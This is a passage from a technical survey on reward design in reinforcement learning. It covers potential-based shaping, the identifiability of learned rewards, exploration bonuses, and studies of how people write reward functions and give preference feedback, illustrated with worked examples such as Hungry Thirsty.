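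The rule that ends an episode is another input, and it can carry knowledge of the task without being part of the reward formula. The walker's episode, for example, ends when it falls. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their experiments because an agent could have learned from them that falling was bad, even with no human feedback. Partly for the same reason, Burda and colleagues treated exploration as one continuous stretch that death does not end. If death cut off a curious agent's future rewards, the agent would learn to stay alive, and some of the behavior that looked like curiosity would result from the designer's choice of when the game ends.

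## What can be proved about each kind of reward

Some properties of these reward functions can be proved from their formulas, without training an agent. A proof covers every environment that meets its assumptions, whereas an experiment covers only those the researchers tried. But the assumptions are often strong. Many results in this section rest on the assumption that the agent finds the best policy for its reward, or that people supply unlimited feedback.

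### The shaping theorem

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, proves the best-known theorem about hand-coded rewards. With the shaping term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), a policy is optimal for a base reward r plus F if and only if it is optimal for r alone.

Adding up the shaping rewards along a path shows why. Over n steps, their discounted sum is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

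Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. As n grows, discounting shrinks γⁿΦ(sₙ) to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This depends on where the agent started but not on what it did afterwards, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking.

Suppose a bicycle moves along a row of four squares, with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move between squares loses 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, one designer adds 3 points for every move to the right between squares. Another uses a potential of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the four squares and 0 at the goal.

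| Route from the first square | Base reward | With the plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 97 |
| One move right and back, then to the goal | 95 | 107 | 95 |
| Fifty such round trips, then to the goal | −3 | 156 | −3 |

With the plain bonus, the agent earns 2 points for a move right and loses 1 for the move back, so it gains a point on each round trip and does best by never reaching the goal. With the potential, it also earns 2 points for a move right but loses 4 for the move back, so a round trip loses 2 points, just as it does without shaping. The final move earns 91 points instead of 100, which cancels the 9 bonus points the agent collected on the way.

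Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

#### Why the dynamics don't matter

The telescoping sum holds for every path and contains no transition probabilities, so the theorem holds for any dynamics. Ng and colleagues' own proof uses Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. It also lowers the Q-values of any fixed policy by Φ(s), so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

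The best policy will therefore still be the one that the base reward favours, even if the designer chooses a poor potential or the environment changes afterwards. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a shaping term of any other form can preserve the best policy only with assumptions about the base reward or the dynamics.

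Müller and Kudenko point out that, for the theorem to hold when episodes end, the potential must be zero in every final state, including the state in which a time limit cuts off training, because no later step cancels the last potential. If the bicycle could fall over on the fourth square, ending the episode, and the designer left the potential there at 9, the agent would keep 9 points for falling near the goal.

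#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem compares the shaped reward with the base reward, so it cannot show whether the base reward was right. The reward function [0, 0.5, 0.5, 1] in Hungry Thirsty makes waiting at the water the best policy when the food is nine steps away. Adding a potential, even one that guides the agent towards the food, will not change the best policy.

A base reward can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives the example of a car that earns 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A drive that succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise ends in a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the agent prefers it to staying parked. If the designer would rather leave the car parked than take that risk, the reward function is wrong, and potential-based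 shaping cannot correct it, whatever the potential.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy soon, or at all. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn tables of Q-values. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, they make the same updates and choose their next actions with the same probabilities. A potential is therefore equivalent to a set of initial estimates, which the agent gradually corrects.

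Poor initial Q-values can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial Q-values are too low may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25 × 25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal value of every state. The agent learned fast when all Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1 it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. A learner's settings therefore affect how quickly it reaches the best policy under a shaped reward, but not which policy is best.

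Shaping also makes single rewards harder to interpret. If Φ is −10 in some state and γ is 0.99, an agent that stays there gets 0.1 points per step from the shaping term, which looks like a reward for idleness. Over an endless run, the discounted total is 10 points, but any other policy that starts in that state also gets a total of 10 points from the shaping term. We can see that the term is harmless only by summing it over a whole path.

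### What feedback cannot settle

With a learned reward, it is not even certain that the data point to one reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* works out how much would remain open with unlimited data. If two reward functions would lead people to give exactly the same feedback, no algorithm can choose between them on that evidence. The paper calls the reward partially identifiable, and lists what each kind of feedback leaves undetermined:

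| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between clips of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot occur |
| Noisy choices between whole runs from a starting state | Rewards for steps the agent cannot reach, and potential-based terms with equal potential in all starting states |
| Demonstrations by an expert who makes more mistakes where they cost less | Rewards for steps the agent cannot reach, any potential-based term, and how a reward is divided among chance outcomes |
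| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, and nearly everything about states the expert never visits |

"Noisy" here means that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. This noise makes the data more informative. If people choose clip A 73 per cent of the time, the formula implies that A's return is 1 higher than the other clip's. If they always chose the better clip, their choices would show only which clip was better, not by how much. In Knox's example, a perfectly consistent judge ranks arriving above staying parked and staying parked above crashing, whether a crash is worth −50 or −100. But the risky drive has an expected return of 4 if a crash is worth −50 and −1 if it is worth −100, so the car should drive only in the first case.

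The first row also depends on comparing clips of different lengths, including a single step with an empty clip. In practice, nobody asks people to make such comparisons. If all clips are equally long, the comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. The constant is harmless in a task that never ends, but it can make the wrong behaviour optimal in a task that does end. In the bicycle task, adding 2 to the reward for every step changes the reward for a move from −1 to 1, so the best policy is to ride around for ever.

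Demonstrations narrow down the reward function less than comparisons do because they show only what the expert did. The all-zero reward function from the previous section fits any single demonstration. It can be ruled out if the expert is known to take every optimal action some of the time, because an expert with that reward would take every possible action some of the time. However, demonstrations can never distinguish a reward function from one that doubles all its rewards.

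### Why equivalent rewards part ways

Much of this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same, because reward functions that fit a perfect expert's demonstrations equally well may all lead to the same optimal policy. The algorithm's choice among them begins to matter when the dynamics change.

Suppose that in Hungry Thirsty the true reward is 1 for every step on which the agent eats, and that the agent becomes thirsty on such a step with probability 0.1. A second reward function gives 10 if the agent becomes thirsty while eating and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for a step of eating is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, the same as under the true reward. Every action has the same Q-value under both functions, so an expert would behave the same way under either, and nobody could tell from demonstrations which one the expert was using.

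If thirst then becomes rarer, occurring on one step in a hundred, eating is still worth 1 under the true reward function but only 0.1 under the second. If thirst never occurs, the second function gives the agent no reason to eat. Comparisons between clips would have revealed the difference, because people would see no reason to prefer a meal that ends in thirst.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves a more general result. For any true reward function, any old and new dynamics, and any table of values for states and actions, some reward function has the same Q-values as the true one under the old dynamics, but its average rewards under the new dynamics match the table wherever the dynamics have changed. Data that depend on the reward only through its Q-values under the old dynamics therefore guarantee nothing about the average rewards for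 those states and actions under the new dynamics.

The proof relies on rewards that may depend on the next state. A designer can rule out this extreme case by letting the reward depend only on the current state and action, but demonstrations remain ambiguous. Suppose an agent in a corridor receives −1 for each step until it reaches a goal at the eastern end. An expert always presses "east", which fits equally well with a reward function that gives 0 for pressing "east" and −2 for pressing "west". If someone swaps the wires so that each button moves the agent in the opposite direction, an agent with the true reward will learn to press "west". An agent with the other reward will stand at the western wall and press "east" indefinitely, because doing so still gives 0.

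The second corridor reward is the true reward plus a potential-based term whose potential is the negative of the distance to the goal. If the reward had depended on the squares the agent left and entered, the shaping theorem would have guaranteed that the optimal policy stayed the same after the rewiring. It failed because it depended on the button instead. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which has been tested in retraining experiments, tries to separate the lasting part of a reward from potential-based terms.

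Collecting data in several environments also narrows the set of possible reward functions. For example, demonstrations under two different rates of thirst would rule out the reward of 10 for becoming thirsty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* finds this more promising than mixing types of feedback within one environment, where most types leave similar ambiguities about the reward. Its results assume that people's feedback follows the algorithm's model of them exactly, which real feedback rarely does.

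### Small errors and large losses

Real data are limited, so a reward model will contain errors. Developers usually measure these errors on examples from the same source as the training data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) examines what low error on such examples implies about regret, the difference in true return between the best policy and the trained one.

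Suppose a reward model for Hungry Thirsty is perfect except in one empty corner, where it gives 1 point per step instead of 0. If the agent that produced the data spent one step in a thousand there, the model's average error on that data is 0.001. A new agent trained on this model can earn 1 point per step by staying in the corner. It would earn less by eating, because it would have to keep going back for water. It therefore never eats, and its regret is as large as possible.

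A stricter limit on the average error helps only if the data also cover every situation. If developers lower the limit to 0.0001, a corner that appears on one step in ten thousand will do the same damage. But if every situation makes up at least one thousandth of the data and the average error is 0.00001, the error cannot exceed 0.01 in any situation, and the best policy for the model loses at most 0.02 points per step.

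Fluri and colleagues proved that, for a given set of data sources with full coverage, a sufficiently low error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. They also proved that, for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. They found similar problems when training penalises the new policy for differing from an earlier one, a common safeguard with language models. This happens because training moves the agent away from the data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats optimising a policy against a learned reward as a change of distribution, after which a previously accurate reward may no longer lead to good behaviour.

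### Guarantees for count bonuses

For intrinsic rewards, the strongest positive results concern bonuses based on counts of the agent's past actions in small environments. *An Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) studies an agent that estimates the transition probabilities and task rewards from experience. The agent adds a bonus of β/√n to the estimated reward for each action in each state, where n is the number of times it has tried that action there, and plans with the result. Strehl and Littman proved that, with high probability, the number of steps on which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best policy is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the desired accuracy and the effective length of the agent's planning.

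The proof relies on optimistic value estimates. With a suitable β, the bonus is at least as large as the likely error in the agent's estimates, so the agent overestimates the value of whatever it has rarely tried. When it acts on such an estimate, it either earns nearly as much as estimated, which means it is acting almost optimally, or reaches unfamiliar states and learns from them. The second outcome can happen only a limited number of times, because each visit raises a count and lowers the corresponding bonus.

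The guarantee has some practical value in the 4 × 4 version of Hungry Thirsty, which has 34 states and six actions, or 204 state-action pairs to try, but none in a video game with a practically unlimited number of screens. It also depends on both the bonus and the planning method, so it does not carry over to a different learner that uses the same bonus.

### The noisy TV in theory

Prediction error has no such guarantee, for a reason that a standard formula makes clear. If x is the outcome and f the agent's prediction, the expected squared error is

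E[(x − f)²] = Var(x) + (E[x] − f)²

The second term comes from the agent's ignorance and disappears as it learns, but the first comes from chance and never disappears. A screen that shows 0 or 1 at random has a variance of 0.25, so even an agent with a perfect model of it receives 0.25 points per step. Suppose learning everything else in the environment yields 10 points in total. A curious agent will have collected more than that from the screen after 41 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the screen forever is worth 25 points. Unless the agent is very short-sighted, the screen is worth more than any limited supply of knowledge, and better learning only makes the difference clearer.

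*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that the problem extends to other intrinsic rewards. In its example, an agent switches on a machine whose alarm may ring once after an unknown delay, or never, and has to choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and its display then stays off. In play mode, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps showing a random colour and a digit that depends on which button the agent presses. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

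Inspecting is a better way to explore than playing. An agent that inspects can imitate the display by tossing a coin, because the odds behind the colours are known. If it plays instead, it cannot work out the missing answer in any fixed time, because the alarm may still ring after any length of silence.

An agent rewarded for surprise will still choose play. The first observation is worth two bits of surprise on average in either mode. After that, the random colour adds one bit on every second step in play mode, and the dark display adds nothing. Viteri and colleagues proved that every optimal policy for this reward skips inspection, whatever the discount factor. The same holds for a count bonus on observations, if the agent sums the bonus over at least 64 steps. It also holds for empowerment, because the buttons control the digit. The count result is consistent with the guarantee for counts,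 because Strehl and Littman's agent sees the full state and uses the bonus to find a task reward, while here the bonus is the only reward.

One way to avoid this problem is to reward only what the agent learns, as rewards for learning progress do. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, traces this idea to Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. Viteri and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each of them possible, a policy that explores strictly better than another always gains more total information, without discounting. This is not true of every measure of learning, since some depend on how the evidence is spread over time as well as on how much there is. The agent also has to start with a list of the possible worlds, which is seldom available outside small examples.

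### Bonuses that change the best policy

The shaping theorem usually does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same when a designer adds an intrinsic reward to a task reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that bonuses based on counts, prediction error or random network distillation are not potential-based and can therefore change the optimal policy. If the bonus fades, this effect is temporary. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends bonuses that exclude irreducible randomness and fall to zero once the agent understands its environment.

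Episodic bonuses, which reward novelty within the current episode and reset at the start of the next, are meant never to fade. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) examines two of them, E3B and NovelD, and notes that neither has the potential-based form. Suppose an agent in Hungry Thirsty earns 1 point for eating and 1 point for each square it enters for the first time in an episode. Entering a new square earns as much as eating and, unlike eating, doesn't require water. Even after perfect training, the agent would spend part of every episode visiting empty squares.

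*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) extends the shaping theorem to potentials that depend on more than the current state, including the agent's history. It shows how to convert a bonus into this form without changing the set of optimal policies, provided the bonus on a given step does not depend on later actions. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), these conversions in effect subtract all the agent's accumulated intrinsic reward on the last step of an episode.

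The deduction needed to cancel an early bonus can be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an episode of 200 steps, a bonus of 1 on the first step needs a deduction of about 7.5 on the last step (1/0.99²⁰⁰). The agent still gets the early encouragement, but has to learn to connect the penalty at the end with the bonus at the start.

### The best reward for a limited learner

All these results treat the optimal policy as something to protect. Singh, Lewis and Barto started instead from what the agent achieves during its lifetime, including the time it spends learning. In the notation of Singh and colleagues in 2010, the optimal reward function for an agent A is

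r*_A = arg max over r of E[F(h)]

where h is everything that happens to the agent as it learns with reward r in an environment drawn at random from some set, and F(h) is its score on the task metric. The search includes the metric itself as a possible reward. The optimal reward can therefore never do worse than the metric, and the question is whether it does better.

An ideal learner with unlimited time does not benefit from a reward that differs from the metric, because it would learn to maximise the metric if rewarded with it directly. Real learners can benefit, because they run out of time, remember too little or rely on wrong assumptions. For example, in their 2009 search through 3,240 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, Singh and colleagues used an agent that learned by Q-learning. This method would eventually have found the best policy for any of these functions, but the agent had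 only 75,000 steps to learn.

One experiment compared three groups of reward functions. The first, which includes the success metric itself, gave a positive reward for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. The second could use any two numbers, one for being hungry and one for not being hungry. The third could also take thirst into account. The first group probably did so badly because the agent's initial Q-values were close to 0, so an action that earned 0 looked no worse than one it had never tried. A small negative reward for hunger makes familiar actions look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores.

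Only the third group could gain further from a thirst penalty, which worked best at 0.04 points per step. The metric does not include thirst, so a designer who copied it would have missed this. The best function also gives 1 point when the agent has eaten and is thirsty but only 0.5 when it has eaten and isn't thirsty, even though thirst prevents the next meal. Someone who inferred the designer's wishes from these numbers would get them partly wrong.

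In a second experiment, the reward differed even more from the metric. Two boxes stood in corners of the same 6 × 6 grid. A closed box could contain food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food during the first 10,000. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. Under the best one, a hungry agent usually lost 0.05 points per step but only 0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore practised opening boxes while they were empty, and already knew how when food appeared. With the best reward based on eating alone, it could only start learning this at step 10,000.

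Singh and colleagues argued in 2010 that a potential-based term could hardly have achieved the same, because its effect fades as the agent learns. The habit of opening boxes would have to last until the food appeared. The bird and the worms are a clearer example. The best policy that agent could compute for the metric left it stuck, so it needed a reward that kept it exploring all its life, and a term that provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged cannot provide this.

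### Moving a reward to another learner

The search for r*_A averages over many environments, so the resulting reward function suits a range of them. But it is the best reward for one agent, A, and may not generalise to others, because part of it may be there only to make up for A's weaknesses.

If the bird could remember which corridors it had searched and plan around them, it would not need a large bonus for variety. With a perfect planner, no reward function could lead to more worms than the metric itself, and one that mainly rewards variety might lead to fewer. The benefit of negative rewards for hunger in Hungry Thirsty likewise depends on Q-values starting near 0. A learner with very high initial values would explore anyway, and one with very low values might need a larger penalty. Knox reports that the reward functions that perform best in Hungry Thirsty with one combination of algorithm,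 settings and task can be suboptimal with another.

Knox therefore advises designers to first write a reward function that expresses only what they want, and to add a separate shaping function if the agent needs help. When the learner changes, they can keep the first function and revise or drop the second. The two functions can also have different discount factors, and readers can learn what the agent is meant to do from the first function alone. This works well when the agent only needs help learning the best policy sooner. For an agent like the bird, which cannot carry out the best policy, the designer has to choose between a reward that represents the task and one that gets the bird to eat worms.

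## Studies of people writing and reading reward functions

In theory, a reward function can suit one learner and fail with another, but proofs can't establish how often this happens or whether designers notice. Booth and colleagues investigated both questions in Hungry Thirsty, first with a large computer experiment and then with a study of 30 people trained in reinforcement learning.

They also surveyed 24 practitioners, 22 of whom had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, as the designers of self-driving systems did. Fifteen had drawn on a function someone else had written, so a reward tuned for one learner can end up being used with another.

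### Rankings that change with the learner

In the computer experiment, each of the four numbers in the reward function could take one of nine values from −1 to 1. Booth and colleagues removed functions that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196. They used Q-learning to train ten agents on each function, for 2,000 episodes per agent, and counted the steps on which the agents were not hungry. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained new agents and compared the rankings of the reward functions.

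They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of reward functions ranked in the same order under both settings, minus the share ranked in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Settings compared | Reward functions | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning, discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
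| Q-learning, discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Q-learning, learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

PPO, A2C and DDQN are common algorithms that train neural networks. They take longer to run, so Booth and colleagues tested them on only 107 reward functions, which the experts in the second study had written. A tau of 0.07 means that two settings agree on the order of about 53 or 54 pairs in 100, hardly more than chance.

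The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] is an extreme case. In 1,000 further runs with a discount factor of 0.8, agents were not hungry on about 47 of the 200 steps in an average training episode, compared with about 6 steps with a discount factor of 0.99. The size of the penalties may explain this difference. Never eating has a value of −5 with the lower discount factor and −100 with the higher one, so a learner whose estimates start near zero must revise them much further with the higher one.

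The scores cover the whole of training, so they favour fast learning. A reward function with a low rank might still produce a good policy eventually. Chance differences between runs also push tau towards zero, and ten runs per function may not be enough to average them out. Some reward functions did transfer well. [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] came first at a discount factor of 0.99, and in the repeat runs at 0.8 and 0.5 it did at least as well as the functions that had come first there. It fell clearly behind only when the learning rate changed. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the task metric itself, [0, 0, 1, 1].

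### How experts choose the numbers

For the second study, Booth and colleagues recruited 30 people, most of them PhD students, from four US research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. They were told that food and water would lie in randomly chosen corners. The ten people whose agents did best would receive a bonus of $10.

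To check the submitted reward functions, the researchers computed the best policy for each and tested whether an agent following it would eat as much as one following the best policy for the metric. This check doesn't depend on how well an agent learns, so any failure comes from the reward function or the discount factor submitted with it. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 functions passed (83 per cent). With food and water in opposite corners, 14 passed (47 per cent).

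Bad luck with the layouts explains only some of the failures. The notebook drew a new layout for each training run, and a third of the possible layouts have food and water in opposite corners. Someone who trained four agents had about a one-in-five chance of never seeing such a layout.

#### A reward for drinking forever

Most of the experts (83 per cent) chose numbers by judging how good each situation was. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The resulting function was [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

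The order is sensible, but the agent maximises the sum of its rewards. The table shows the calculation for an average successful trip on the 4 × 4 grid when the food is nine steps from the water.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the water and reaching the food, hungry but not thirsty | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Eating without becoming thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 |
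| Becoming thirsty while eating | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

A successful trip thus earns 0.09 points per step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on about ten steps out of eleven and loses 1 on the other, an average of 0.18. On 61 per cent of trips, the agent becomes thirsty before it can eat and has to turn back. With these trips included, going back and forth loses about 0.08 points per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever.

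The penalty of −1 is the main reason the agent earns more by staying at the water than by going back and forth. The penalty is for the worst situation, but the agent has to go through that situation every time it walks back from the food. If the −1 were 0, going back and forth would earn about 0.31 points per step and staying at the water 0.27. Another participant, P5, noticed the same problem in their own function and remarked that the agent would incur the penalty on the way back to the water.

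Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned how rewards add up or how often the agent would be in each situation, and doing so did not guarantee success. One expert, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which has that effect when the food is far away.

The experts could have avoided the problem by copying the metric, which is valid on every layout by definition and which every available algorithm could learn from. But 97 per cent of them added shaping, and not in the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Booth and colleagues see the results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants.

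#### Discarding the better function

The experts tried about four reward functions each, and many did not submit the one that worked best across learners. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every function a participant had tried, using standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier function beat the final one by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. Fifteen of 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted. The 22 exclude eight who had tried only one function or had submitted one that failed even on the easy layouts.

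P20, for example, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], with which DDQN agents were not hungry on about 28 steps per episode. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], with which the agents were not hungry on about one step in every five episodes.

The 68 per cent figure probably overstates overfitting. A difference of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes is four steps per episode, and an advantage with only one of the three algorithms was enough to count as overfitting. When the researchers compared averages over all three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfitted. Neither comparison shows whether the final function was better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, as the formal definition of overfitting requires, so some of the participants counted may simply have chosen a worse function.

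### Non-experts read better than they write

Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested reading and writing separately, mostly on people who had never taken a course in AI. The tasks involved a robot moving a suitcase, stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to carry a passenger and charge its battery. Each task had six or seven facts that could be true or false, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions. The reward function was a table that listed the points for taking a certain action while a certain fact was true.

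In the reading test, 15 people saw a finished reward table and picked which of three videos showed the behaviour it would produce. They were right in 91 per cent of cases. In the writing test, another 15 people watched a video and tried to fill in a table that would produce the same behaviour. Only 47 per cent of their tables did so, and about one in five of those also made some other behaviour equally good.

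The writing test is harder than the reading test. A reader who guesses has a one-in-three chance of being right. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed, a score of 91 per cent would mean that people knew it about 87 per cent of the time. Writers had to fill in a table of roughly 30 cells, which took about two and a half minutes, while readers took one and a half. The writers also rated the work as much more demanding.

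Part of the difficulty came from the design of the test. In two smaller follow-ups, one with changed videos and the other with a simpler way of assigning points, 67 per cent of the rewards were correct. Participants could also describe the task as a goal, by listing the facts that should be true at the end. They found this easier but did no better. In the main study, only 18 per cent of their goals were correct, and the incorrect ones often included facts that were true only halfway through.

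Recognising what a hand-coded reward function does is therefore poor evidence of being able to write one. The high reading score also comes from tasks that had no chance events and in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary for such reasons. P25's mistake could not have occurred in these tasks, because it depended on small rewards that the agent could collect forever. P25 also made a reading error, by not foreseeing what four numbers would lead an agent to do.

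These results are hard to compare with those of other studies because researchers measure understanding in different ways. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes studies that asked people to predict an agent's next action, identify its best path or describe its approach in their own words, and notes that no comprehensive test existed. Participants in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) did the reverse, using explanations of an agent's behaviour to infer which of two reward components mattered more to the agent.

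### What a preference expresses

With human feedback, people don't have to choose any numbers, but the algorithm has to interpret their choices. The usual Bradley-Terry method assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. Their measure is regret, which in an environment without chance events is

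regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best return the agent could still get from a state. A clip that contains only optimal actions has a regret of zero.

Suppose a car loses 1 point per move and is four moves from its destination, so V(start) is −4. In one clip it moves twice towards the destination, and in the other it moves twice away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. The first car ends two moves from the destination, which gives a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The second ends six moves away, which gives a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With regret in place of partial return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98 per cent of people will choose the first clip.

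Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions with a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. They taught participants the true reward function as gains and losses in dollars, then collected 1,812 preferences between pairs of short clips from 50 people. The prediction loss was 0.57 with regret and 0.62 with partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The losses for regret and partial return correspond to typical probabilities of 57 and 54 per cent for the choices people actually made. Regret's advantage is consistent but modest, and both formulas left much of people's behaviour unexplained.

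The choice of formula mattered more when data were scarce. With 18 to about 90 preferences, reward functions learned with the regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return formula. With several hundred preferences or more, both formulas did well, although the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return formula. Without that part, the partial-return formula produced policies worse than random driving.

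The judges in this study and the experts in Hungry Thirsty both seem to have been judging an agent's prospects. P25 was right that an agent is better off without thirst, because it can then go and eat, but the learner treated being without thirst as a reward to collect on every step. People who prefer a clip of a car approaching its destination are also judging prospects, so an algorithm that treats their choices as based on sums of rewards can produce unintended shaping.

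#### Changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's answers closer to what the algorithm assumes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one experiment, they changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret.

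In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate either partial return or regret before they gave preferences. Both kinds of training made people's preferences fit the formula they were taught more closely. But the reward functions learned from the partial-return group's preferences performed worse than those learned from untrained people's preferences. The researchers attribute this to information that partial return leaves out. In a third experiment, people learned one of the formulas and then judged clips from a different game. Untrained people's preferences still fitted regret better than the preferences of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

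The groups were small, and all the tasks were simple grids in which people could often see which decision was better. To judge by regret, people need some idea of how a good player would act, which they may not have in harder tasks. Still, understanding a reward model would require knowing the wording of the question used to collect its training data.

### Judges who disagree with themselves

Both formulas treat a person's inconsistency as random noise around a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of stable preferences in two collections of ratings used in language model research. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person, rating harmfulness, gave 100 to a request for ways to override a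 nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

These are extreme examples. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases. People who rated more consistently gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so collecting more ratings would not cancel out the difference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the ratings would produce a better reward model.

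Comparisons have the same problem as ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. If each person has a fixed preference and independently reports it with the same probability each time, that probability is 80 per cent (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a perfect reward model would then fail to match one human answer in five. The researchers therefore tested models only on pairs for which people had called one answer much better.

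Clear instructions help, but they don't remove disagreement. A small group of PhD students labelled the data for *Omni-Reward* (2025) using a written criterion for each comparison, and the researchers still discarded 15 per cent of samples because the students could not agree. Removing disputed samples makes a dataset cleaner, but the resulting benchmark doesn't test the cases on which people differ. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which disagreement reflected ambiguous questions or different values, so a single pooled score can hide some people's views.

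Contradictory data may also make a reward model harder to understand. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on a mix of pairs that expressed opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text formatting. A person reading the judges' instructions would not expect such a model to reward formatting.

### Finding the fault in a learned reward

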